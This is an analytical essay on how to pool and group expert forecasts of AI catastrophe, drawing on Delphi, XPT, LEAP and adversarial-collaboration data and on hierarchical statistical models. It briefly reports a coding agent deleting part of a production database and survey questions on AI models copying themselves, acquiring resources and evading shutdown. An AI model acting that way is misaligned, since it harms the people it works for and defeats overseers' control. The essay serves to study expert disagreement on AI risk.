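Their policy conclusions are less convincing. They sensibly recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. But they also reject restrictions on AI development, saying these would probably increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how they can know whether a restriction would raise or lower it. They argue that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so they would presumably reply that supporters of restrictions bear the burden of proof. But leaving AI unrestricted also exposes people to whatever danger there is, and reasonable people reject the belief that the danger is small.

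### Decisions that need a weight

The main reply to everyone who would keep the groups apart is that decision makers have to weight them anyway. Suppose a safety rule would certainly prevent an AI catastrophe and would cost 5% as much as the catastrophe. A government that wants to minimise its expected losses should adopt the rule if the probability of catastrophe is above 5%. The sceptics, at 0.1%, would reject it, and the concerned group, at 25%, would adopt it. If w is the weight on the concerned group, the break-even point is where

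25w + 0.1(1 − w) = 5

which gives a w of about 0.2. A government that turns the rule down is acting as if the concerned group deserves less than a fifth of the weight, whether or not anyone in the government has thought about it.

The range is enough to decide on the rule when every group's figure falls on the same side of the threshold. If the rule cost 0.05% as much as the catastrophe, both groups would support it, and if it cost 30% as much, both would reject it. Requiring companies to report serious incidents might be cheap enough for sceptics to accept. The range may also be enough if a government would lose little by waiting while researchers test the assumption that divides the groups.

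Keeping the groups' estimates apart isn't enough to decide on something like a long pause in AI development, which would be very expensive but might prevent a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe that would justify a pause could easily fall between the groups' estimates, and waiting for better evidence would itself be a decision not to pause. Ha-Duong mentions decision rules that allow for this disagreement by returning a set of permissible actions instead of a single best one, but someone still has to pick an action from the set.

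Even the theory of evidence has a standard way to produce a single probability. Philippe Smets, who developed the version Ha-Duong used, proposed that someone who has to act should divide any support for a set of outcomes equally among them. Applied to Ha-Duong's published results, this gives a probability of about 15% for warming above 4.5°C, not far from the plain average of 11%. Dividing support equally is itself a weighting, and critics point out that it fits poorly with a theory meant to represent ignorance.

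Leaving the weights to the decision maker also carries a political risk. Ha-Duong warns that when experts disagree, policymakers tend to focus on the results that best support their interests. A minister who wants to approve a giant data centre could quote the sceptics' 0.1% and an opponent could quote the concerned group's 25%, both accurately and from the same survey.

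## Can AI experts be sorted by the reasons they give?

Partial pooling, discounting and separate reporting all require the analyst to know which experts reason alike. She therefore needs a probability and a rationale from each expert, but AI surveys rarely collect both in a usable form. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 Delphi studies on AI futures from 2014 to 2024, but these covered subjects such as health care, manufacturing and general AI capabilities. On catastrophes, the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues collected probabilities but only patchy rationales, while a survey by Severin Field collected well-organized reasons but no probabilities. A monthly forecasting panel asks its members for both a probability and a rationale.

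### Probabilities with patchy reasons

Saeri and colleagues recruited their 272 experts from 37 countries through direct invitations, referrals, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through referrals, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk.

The study covered 24 risks, from toxic content to AI systems pursuing their own goals, over the five years to 2030. Experts estimated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The 21.5% estimate for dangerous capabilities (interval 16.9% to 26.4%) comes from about 120 people. The estimate fell to 12% when experts assumed that companies and governments would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce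 the risk.

The definition of a catastrophe is broad and includes a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, a global collapse of democracy, and a power failure across several countries. For comparison, Saeri and colleagues cite probability estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 from forecasting tournaments, one of which used a threshold of 800 million deaths.

The comments circulated between rounds came with summaries written by a language model. The rationales could affect the results only through this feedback, because the published figures are plain means over the raters. Saeri and colleagues call the intervals bootstrapped but don't specify what they resampled. The width of the intervals suggests that they resampled individual experts. If 120 answers have a standard deviation of 27 points, which is plausible for a mean of 21.5%, the standard error is 27/√120, or about 2.5 points, which gives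 an interval about as wide as the published one. Resampling individuals treats them as independent. An analyst who thought the experts fell into groups would have to resample whole groups, and she would learn very little from this if there were only two or three.

The study's supplement prints up to five excerpts from the rationales for each risk. They carry no identifiers, so a reader can't match them to probabilities or tell which ones come from the same person. Saeri and colleagues also chose excerpts that didn't repeat each other's reasoning, whereas grouping experts requires finding the reasoning they share. The study's public dashboards, MIT's *Delphi findings*, also arrange the commentary by risk rather than by expert. According to the paper, all the data are public. If the files link each comment to its author's estimates, someone could try to code the rationales into groups.

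### Tidy reasons without probabilities

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 responses (about 10%). Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Field wrote the statements by having Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, extract objections to AI safety concerns from 42 interviews with AI experts, then rewording the top nine.

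Field concludes that AI experts cluster into two viewpoints, "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". Five of the nine statements define the two viewpoints.

| Statement | Viewpoint | Share agreeing | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | Tool | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | Tool | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
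| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | Tool | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | Agent | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Agent | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

These are clusters of statements, and Field did not assign respondents to groups. Field drew a line between two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant, then looked at which statements were linked.

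With a correlation of 0.25, many respondents hold views from both camps. If the answers followed a normal distribution, 58% of respondents would be on the same side of the median for both statements, compared with 50% if the statements were unrelated. In the table, the share who think catastrophic risks are overstated and the share who think researchers should be concerned about them add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents agreed with both statements.

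Safety researchers' answers stand out in the table, while academics and people in industry gave fairly similar answers. But the safety researchers' nine published means are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship programme where Field ran the survey, so they may also have influenced one another.

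Despite the "P(doom)" in its title, the paper reports no question asking for a probability. People with the "tool" view presumably give lower probabilities of catastrophe than people with the "agent" view. But partial pooling depends on the size of that difference and on how much people with the same view disagree, and the survey can't show either.

### A panel that asks for both

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is more promising. Its 339 experts answer new forecasting questions every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In the first three surveys, they spent a median of 44 minutes per survey and wrote rationales averaging 92 words. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, so grouping them by occupation would be a poor substitute for reading their rationales.

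In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Median expert, by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel comes much closer to what grouping needs, because it gives both probabilities of a real catastrophe and written reasons. An analyst would still have to sort the reasons into groups.

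### What can go wrong in the coding

People often don't explain their answers unless they have to. In the Delphi study, 125 experts claimed expertise in the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, but the sample feedback page for that risk lists only 12 comments under "Reasoning". An analyst could put the experts who didn't comment in a separate group, but they have nothing else in common. If she drops them, she may be left with the experts who feel most strongly.

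Experts who explain their answers often give several reasons. One Delphi expert defended concern about AI goals by citing a coding agent that had deleted part of a production database, and then an AI system that might create a deadly virus while running laboratory experiments. It's unclear whether to group this person with those who worry about malfunctions or those who worry about extinction. Recording every reason avoids that choice, but nine possible reasons allow 512 combinations, almost twice the number of experts on the panel.

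Experts can also use the same fact to support opposite conclusions. LEAP asked when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters who expected this early cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected it late argued that governments don't need to step in when companies hold back voluntarily. A coder who records only the topic of each reason would put the two groups together.

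Optimists and pessimists about AI catastrophe both wrote that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. A useful coding scheme has to capture whether experts expect governments to act in time, which many won't write down.

Experts may think of some of their reasons after choosing their estimates. Saeri and colleagues pre-filled experts' earlier answers in later rounds, so an expert who commented late may have been defending a figure already on the screen. One expert commenting on overreliance on AI began with "I stand by my prior estimates" and then mentioned lawyers who had used AI-invented material in court. That example may have shaped the original estimate, or the expert may have thought of it later. Grouping is meant to find experts whose errors have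 a common source. If experts pick reasons to fit their estimates, those who share a reason will give similar estimates even though the reason didn't influence those estimates.

Rationales can also show that experts were answering different questions. One Delphi expert wrote that AI-enabled scams already exceed the catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, a figure apparently reached by spreading the $100 billion over five years. Someone who imagines a single disaster would give a very different answer. These two people belong in different groups, but the groups should not be pooled afterwards, because the hierarchical model treats all group values as varying around one overall probability.

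Even careful coders will sometimes classify the same reason differently. For example, one Delphi expert argued that harm comes from "human values imprinted into the model" and not from AI having its own goals. One coder might file this under "AI is a tool", while another might read it as a warning that training can give a model bad values.

### Why the estimates can't define the groups

Splitting experts into high and low estimators and then reading each side's rationales is a sensible way to explain a disagreement to readers, but it can't supply the groups for a pooling model. The LEAP reports do something like this. Murphy and colleagues describe the reasons behind fast and slow forecasts of AI progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute contrasts the arguments of people who gave high and low figures.

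Suppose 100 experts all reason the same way, and their answers are normally distributed around 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points. An analyst who splits them at the median gets one group that averages 22% and another that averages 38%. About 64% of the variance lies between the groups. A hierarchical model would therefore estimate a high correlation within each group and count the 100 experts as about three, even though the groups exist only because of the split.

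An analyst who grouped experts by their estimates wouldn't discover the mistake by reading their rationales afterwards. Experts who said 40% will tend to mention dangers and those who said 20% will tend to mention safeguards, even if they all weighed the same considerations. The analyst would conclude that different reasons had produced the groups' different estimates, when the estimates were bound to differ because she had sorted by them.

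Field's viewpoints have a milder form of this problem. The statement that catastrophic risks are overstated is a judgment about the probability, not a reason for it. If a future survey used it to sort people and then compared their estimates, the groups would differ almost by definition. The statement that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks has nearly the same flaw. The remaining statements, about goals, off switches and self-preservation, would be a reasonable starting point for a list of reasons.

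### Blind coding and agreement between coders

The best protection against circular grouping is to hide the estimates from the coders. Besides removing the column of probabilities, someone would have to delete figures and phrases such as "quite likely" from the comments before the coders saw them, because Delphi experts often wrote things like "I assign 30% to severe harm". The coders should also settle their list of reasons on a separate batch of rationales, so that nobody can adjust the categories after seeing which ones separate the estimates best.

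At least two people should then code every rationale independently. Raw agreement is misleading if one category is much more common than the other. Suppose two coders sort 100 rationales into "tool" and "agent", each puts 80 under "tool", and they agree on 80 rationales. They would have agreed on 68 by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement that also works with missing data and more than two coders, corrects for this:

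α = 1 − (observed disagreement)/(disagreement expected by chance)

Here the score is 1 − 0.20/0.32, or about 0.38. Perfect agreement would give 1 and guessing would give about 0, so 80% agreement is much weaker than it sounds.

Random coding errors make the groups look more alike. Take two equally large groups whose answers average 10% and 50%. If coders put one person in five in the wrong group, the groups will appear to average 18% and 42%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 24 and the spread within each group grows, so the model's results move closer to those of simple pooling. Such errors are fairly harmless compared with those that arise if coders can sense how worried a writer is and sort by tone, because the groups will then look more distinct than they are.

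### Groups learned from the data

Some statistical models don't require the analyst to fix the groups beforehand. *Getting the right mix of experts* (2008) proposes a hierarchical model that uses a Dirichlet process, a method that lets the number of groups grow with the data. The model allows several experts to share parameters, and the decision maker's final distribution can have more than one peak.

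In a Dirichlet process, each new expert joins an existing group with a probability proportional to its size or starts a new one. If there are already n experts, n_k of them in group k, the probabilities are

n_k/(n + a) for joining group k, and a/(n + a) for starting a new group

The analyst chooses the value of a. With 272 experts, she expects about 6 groups before seeing the data if a is 1, and about 21 if a is 5. The data can change the number of groups, but her choice still has some influence on it.

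Such a model is much less crude than a split at the median because it accounts for uncertainty about which group each expert belongs to. If 100 experts all reason alike, it could put them in one group. But if the analyst gives it only the estimates, it will group experts with similar estimates, whatever their reasons. She could instead run it on the coded rationales and add the estimates only after the groups are set.

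A mixed-membership model lets an expert belong partly to several groups, which seems well suited to experts who give more than one reason. In a simple version, an expert's log-odds are the average of the groups' log-odds, weighted by membership. Suppose experts who worry only about misuse typically say 10%, and those who worry only about loss of control typically say 50%. For an expert who belongs half to each group, the model predicts 25%.

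That prediction is wrong if the two reasons describe separate routes to catastrophe. A person who accepts both and thinks they are independent should say 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%. Averaging makes sense for someone who can't decide between the two arguments, but a short comment that mentions both often doesn't show whether the writer is undecided or believes both.

### Language models as coders

Coding hundreds of rationales by hand is slow, so analysts will probably use language models. In *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) adapted computational text analysis to study forecasters' reasoning. The 2026 tournament study by Karvetski, Huang and colleagues also suggests that language models can detect useful patterns of reasoning in a text, such as whether a forecaster considered past cases.

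The assumption an estimate depends on is harder to find because the expert may not state it outright. An expert who writes only about automated hacking may assume that AI will soon outperform the best human hackers. A model's labels can also change with the wording of the category definitions, the choice of model and how the analyst combines repeated runs. Even consistent labels can be wrong, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

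In the Delphi study, the AI-written summary of comments on AI pursuing its own goals ended by dividing the panel into experts who thought the risk unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic" and experts who thought it implausible with current systems. This grouping left out an expert who had called catastrophic risk "quite likely" without further safeguards, even though the summary correctly reported the same expert's forecast that models will be able to complete 40- to 80-hour engineering tasks by 2030. The research team reviewed the summary but didn't catch the omission.

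The panel then received the summary, and at least one expert wrote a rebuttal to a line in it. If a model's sorting affects what experts read in one round, it may also affect the reasons they give in the next. An analyst who wants to group experts by their own reasons should therefore use rationales written before any feedback.

This is only one summary, and newer models may do better, but the 2025 and 2026 AI surveys offer little evidence either way. Field reports no measure of agreement between Claude and a human coder, and Saeri and colleagues report none for their summaries. A language model seems good enough to produce a first draft of the coding, but people should check a random sample of it. The model can't realistically be expected to agree with them more often than they agree with one another, because when two specialists can't agree on which group a rationale belongs to, there is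 no correct label.

### A study that could settle it

LEAP would be a good place to test the idea, since it already collects probabilities and rationales from the same people and is due to continue until 2028. The organisers could ask a random half of the panel to give their reasons before their probability and the other half to give them after. If the order changes which reasons people give, some of the reasons are probably after-the-fact justifications. The organisers could also require everyone to mark which items on a fixed list affected their estimate, so that no rationales are missing. They could then repeat the question six months later to see whether people still give the same reasons.

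After blind coding, the analyst would leave out one expert at a time and predict that expert's log-odds from the rest of the group. The analyst would then repeat this for a thousand random shuffles of the group labels. If the real groups predict no better than the shuffled ones, knowing the experts' reasons doesn't help predict their answers, and there is no case for grouping by rationale. If the real groups do predict better, partial exchangeability is a fair description of the panel.

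Only questions with known outcomes can show whether grouping makes a pooled forecast more accurate. LEAP has many questions that will resolve within a few years. The analyst could use them to compare the accuracy of the hierarchical model with groups, the same model without groups, and the plain median. The tests of the Bayesian Delphi did not include this comparison. The questions would need to be varied, because one surprise, such as much faster AI progress than anyone expected, could make dozens of forecasts inaccurate at once. As with performance weights, better forecasts of electricity use or benchmark scores would be only modest evidence that grouping improves forecasts of catastrophes.

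## Do the reasons account for the gap between estimates?

Grouping by rationale assumes that people who give the same reasons will give similar estimates, apart from noise. Neither the Delphi study of 272 experts nor Field's survey can test this. But in two other projects, forecasters gave both estimates and reasons and argued about AI risk for weeks or months. If their estimates followed from the arguments they knew, the exchange should have brought those estimates closer together.

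### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Williams, in a post written with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 169 participants in all. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the stages. Everyone first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts online in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second discussion, after which everyone forecast again.

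*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a broader category of AI catastrophe, the medians were 12% for the experts and 2.13% for the superforecasters.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The researchers say this would be puzzling if people weighed the evidence as ideal Bayesians. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially about events too distant for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. That explanation fits the finding that the people most worried about AI made extreme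 forecasts only for the long run. If it is right, some participants chose their reasons to suit their estimates.

Some short-run forecasts can now be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined the 38 questions, out of 172, with known outcomes. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
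|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Faster progress than almost anyone expected probably explains all four results, so the evidence favouring the experts is closer to a single ratio of two or four to one than to the roughly 65 to 1 you get by multiplying the four ratios. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so we can't tell from the scores whose reasons to trust about extinction. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts, which requires no knowledge of their reasons, improved on individual accuracy by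 about one standard deviation.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never thought through the case for AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two of them experts, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had written good rationales. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. To find them, the organisers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. An existential catastrophe meant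 either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the world population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

Participants read background material, debated on a forum and held one-on-one video calls, most of them with a moderator.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
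| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only about 8% in log-odds. Even that overstates the effect of the debate, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the reaction of governments and the public to AI risk, which had grown after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected a typo.

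Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gap. In a closing survey, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and the two sides' lists mostly matched. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned. Unfamiliarity may explain some of the low estimates in a large survey, but it can't explain much of the gap between people who had spent 80 hours on the subject.

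A defender of grouping can fairly reply that hearing an argument is different from accepting it, and that an analyst would group people by the arguments they accept. But the study suggests that some estimates depend only weakly on any argument. One sceptic raised an estimate a hundredfold, to one in a million, and said the last revision came with "frankly very little in the way of logic".

### Questions that might close the gap

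Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for short-term questions whose answers might change people's minds. Rosenberg and colleagues collected forecasts on about three dozen, nearly all of which will resolve by 2030. The most promising question was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown.

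To measure how much an answer would help, the researchers paired every sceptic with every concerned participant. The typical pair on this question was Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a concerned participant, as the report calls them.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if testers find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
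| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The geometric mean of the pair's odds gives a 22% chance that testers will find the abilities. Weighting the last two gaps accordingly gives

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

which is about one point less than today. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure of disagreement and put the reduction at about 5%. Nearly all of the agreement would come from Yael relaxing if nothing alarming turned up. If testers did find the abilities, the two would be further apart in percentage points than they are now.

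Given the 5% figure, the gap will probably still be there in 2030, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the gap reasons explain. Suppose two people disagree only about whether AI systems in the 2070s will try to seize power. That one reason explains their whole disagreement, but no question that resolves in 2030 will settle it. Rosenberg and colleagues also didn't ask how people would respond to several surprises at once.

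Differences in how people would react to the same event are a bigger problem for grouping, because they show that people who reach the same conclusion can have different models of how the world works. Asked about a year of global economic growth above 15% by 2070, ten participants said it would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. The concerned camp split six to five, with the majority saying it would lower their estimate. Some thought such growth would show that people can control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was near. On the METR question, five concerned participants would raise their estimates by 5 to 20 percentage points, but one would drop from 60% to 3%, reasoning that an AI system that openly demonstrated such abilities would probably be well-intentioned.

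Each camp also said it would learn a lot if experts of its own kind changed their minds. The median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6% if at least three of five named safety researchers halved theirs. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question wouldn't change their estimates at all. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster's estimate would reach 5%. A written rationale might never mention whom its author trusts, although that trust may affect the estimate more than the arguments listed.

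### Starting assumptions

If people know the same arguments and still give very different numbers, much of the difference probably comes from their starting assumptions. Both camps used an argument about long chains of events. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while concerned participants said that many things would have to go right for it to survive.

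An estimate of extinction risk can depend heavily on whether extinction or survival requires several things to happen together. With five independent steps, each equally likely to go right or wrong, the probability of extinction is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, if extinction requires all five to go wrong, but about 97% if survival requires all five to go right. Two people could therefore agree on the odds of every step and reach very different estimates because they disagree about which outcome requires all five. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* described this as a question of who bears the burden of proof, and thought it fell on the concerned side because nothing like an AI catastrophe has happened before.

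The camps also began with different views of how fast the world changes. Sceptics tended to assume that change is usually slow. Concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent species, such as large mammals on most continents, and they put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments.

The camps gave much closer estimates when asked about different outcomes and time limits. The median probability that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make life miserable for most people within the next thousand years. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was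 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned.

A good part of the disagreement about extinction by 2100 is about how soon the danger will arrive. Timing is a kind of reason, and survey designers can ask about it directly. An analyst who relies on volunteered comments may miss it, because a person who expects the danger in 2045 and one who expects it in 2450 can both write that AI systems will be hard to control. Grouping people by that comment would put very different estimates together, and the label "people worried about control" would be misleading because their estimates depend mainly on when they expect the danger.

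### Measuring how much the groups explain

A simple check on any grouping is the share of variance between groups. Write y_ig for the log-odds of expert i in group g, ȳ_g for the average of that group's n_g members and ȳ for the average over everyone. The share is

Σ n_g(ȳ_g − ȳ)² / Σ(y_ig − ȳ)²

where the lower sum runs over all the experts. The share is 1 if everyone in a group gives the same answer and the groups differ, and 0 if all the groups have the same average.

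Rosenberg and colleagues published all 22 final estimates, so readers can calculate how much of the variance their two camps account for. The average log-odds are −1.4 for the concerned (19%) and −7.4 for the sceptics (0.06%). The sum of squares between camps is 197 and the total is 327, so the camps account for 60% of the variance in log-odds.

That is a generous benchmark for grouping by reasons, because the organisers chose the camps for their disagreement about the estimate itself. Even so, 40% of the variance is within the camps. If a coder working only from the rationales put two randomly chosen people from each camp in the wrong one, the share of variance between camps would fall from 60% to about 25% on average.

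Any grouping of experts will explain some of the variance in their estimates by chance. If an analyst sorts N experts into G groups at random, the expected share of variance explained is (G − 1)/(N − 1). For 22 people that is about 5% with two groups and 24% with six, so six groups that explained 30% would be only slightly better than random ones.

The result also depends on the scale and on a few extreme answers. Excluding the two sceptics who said one in a million raises the share of variance explained by the camps from 60% to 78%. Using ordinary probabilities instead of log-odds, with all 22 people included, gives 57%, which is close to the original figure, but it changes where the remaining variance lies. More than 90% of it is among the sceptics on the log-odds scale, because their estimates differ by orders of magnitude, while nearly all of it is among the concerned on the ordinary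 scale, because their estimates range from 2.4% to 55%.

### What LEAP can add

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is much bigger than the adversarial collaboration and didn't recruit people into opposing camps. Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of its participants' rationales. They also found that, across all the questions on which people could express uncertainty, each expert's own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation in experts' forecasts and disagreement between experts accounted for 51%.

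The 51% covers all the disagreement between individuals, including those who give the same reasons, so grouping by reasons could explain at most 51% of the total variation. If groups based on reasons accounted for 60% of the disagreement, they would account for about 31% of the total variation. No one appears to have published how much groups coded from LEAP's rationales explain.

Coders would have to allow for differences in how much people write. Superforecasters wrote more than 100 words in 47% of their rationales, compared with 25% for experts. Longer texts mention more reasons, so a coder could easily mistake a difference in length for a difference in reasoning.

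The panel has also begun to repeat questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel's eighth survey was the first to collect updates on a question from the summer of 2025. Comparing the same people's answers over time is a better test than comparing different people once, because a person's general outlook probably changes little in a year. If panellists who added or dropped a reason also moved their forecasts in the direction that change implies, the reason probably affected their forecasts. If forecasts moved just as much when reasons stayed the same, the reason probably had no effect.

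The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers another survey, which asked about AI's effect on AI research and development. The organisers designed it around the idea that AI-driven improvements could lead to an explosion of AI capabilities. An analyst could group panellists by their answers and test whether how fast they expect AI to progress predicts their estimates of catastrophe better than their written reasons do.

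### The reply that the model measures the spread

Defenders of partial pooling can reply that these problems don't rule out the method, because a hierarchical model estimates the spread within groups from the data and doesn't assume that people in a group agree. If reasons explain little of the variation in estimates, the estimated correlation ρ between members of the same group will be low, and the model's result will be close to that of simple pooling.

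The formula for the effective number of experts supports them. Suppose 90 experts give one reason and 10 give another.

| ρ | The 90 count as | The 10 count as | Weight on the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 49% |
| 0.05 | 16.5 | 6.9 | 29% |
| 0.01 | 47.6 | 9.2 | 16% |
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 10% |

As the groups get looser, the small one loses its extra influence. So an analyst who groups people by an irrelevant reason should get roughly the ordinary average, provided the model can estimate how loose the groups are. It could barely do that with the two groups in the pump example.

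The event model also uses a single number, n_W, for the agreement within every group. To match the average and spread of the final estimates, n_W would have to be about 7 for the concerned camp and about 110 for the sceptics, and a value in between would fit neither. Giving each group its own n_W would fix this, but it would mean choosing more hyperparameters when the groups are small.

A harder problem is that the model treats whatever spread is left within a group as independent noise. Suppose 100 experts divide evenly between those who assume the world changes slowly and those who assume it changes fast, and the estimates of any two experts who share an assumption have a correlation of 0.6. Nobody writes the assumption down, so the analyst sorts the experts by their stated reasons, which are unrelated to it. The estimated ρ is then near zero, and the experts count as close to 100 independent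 ones. If she had sorted them by the assumption, each half would have counted as about 1.6 independent experts, for a total of 3.3. The pooled estimate might be much the same either way, but sorting by stated reasons would make its margin of error far too small.

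## Can the model detect an assumption that every group shares?

The unstated assumption in the last example divided the experts, so an analyst could see its effect by sorting them the right way. But no sorting can reveal an assumption that every expert makes. If all the experts overestimate how fast AI will progress, every group's estimate is off in the same direction, and the gaps between groups look the same as they would without the mistake.

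### The error that cancels out

On the log-odds scale, we can write the answer of expert i in group g as

y_ig = θ + b + t_g + s_ig

Here θ is the log-odds that someone with no mistaken assumptions would give, b is the common error, t_g is the deviation of the group and s_ig is the deviation of the individual. Assume that the three kinds of error are independent and average zero, with variances B, T and S. (Earlier formulas used B for the variance between groups, which is T here.)

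Both θ and b drop out when we subtract one group's average from another's, or one expert's answer from another's. An analyst can therefore use the spread of the answers to estimate T and S, but not B. The centre of the answers depends only on θ + b, so a centre of 5% fits a true value of 5% with no common error just as well as a true value of 20% with a large downward one.

With G groups of n experts each, the pooled value is

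ȳ = θ + b + (t₁ + … + t_G)/G + (the sum of all the s_ig)/(Gn)

The common error appears in full because every answer contains it. The average of G independent group deviations has a variance of T/G, and the average of Gn individual deviations has a variance of S/(Gn). The variance of the pooled value around θ is therefore

B + T/G + S/(Gn)

More respondents in the same groups shrink only the last term, and more groups shrink the last two.

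Suppose a survey has three groups of 100 experts and a pooled estimate of 5%, with T at 2.25 and S at 1. If B is 0, the variance is 0.75 + 0.003, and the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 22%. If B is 1, it runs from about 0.4% to 41%.

| Panel | 95% interval if B = 0 | 95% interval if B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 groups of 100 | 1% to 22% | 0.4% to 41% |
| 3 groups of 10,000 | 1% to 22% | 0.4% to 41% |
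| 12 groups of 100 | 2% to 11% | 0.6% to 31% |
| Unlimited groups | exactly 5% | 0.7% to 27% |

A B of 1 is reasonable. At that value, the common error typically multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7, which would turn 5% into 12% or 2%.

The decision maker has to choose B herself, because the survey's answers are equally compatible with any value. Wilson and colleagues in effect set it to zero when they assume that the experts' probabilities centre on the true one. Their event model uses beta distributions instead of log-odds, but that doesn't help it detect a common error. If the decision maker has a firm prior, she can attribute a surprising result partly to b, but her reason for suspecting an error then comes from her prior.

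A larger B doesn't necessarily make the risk look smaller. If she has no strong prior and averages over the possible values of θ, her probability of catastrophe is about 7% when B is 0 and 9% when B is 1, because a probability of 5% has much more room to rise than to fall. If she has a firm prior, a larger B means the survey should move her less. If she only wants to know what experts typically think, she can ignore B, since a mistake that all experts make is part of expert opinion.

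### Where AI experts might all go wrong

Only an assumption that every group shares belongs in B. The belief that safety techniques will keep up with AI separates one group from another, so T already allows for it. Both groups may believe that AI will keep progressing quickly, and if they are wrong, they share that error and it belongs in B.

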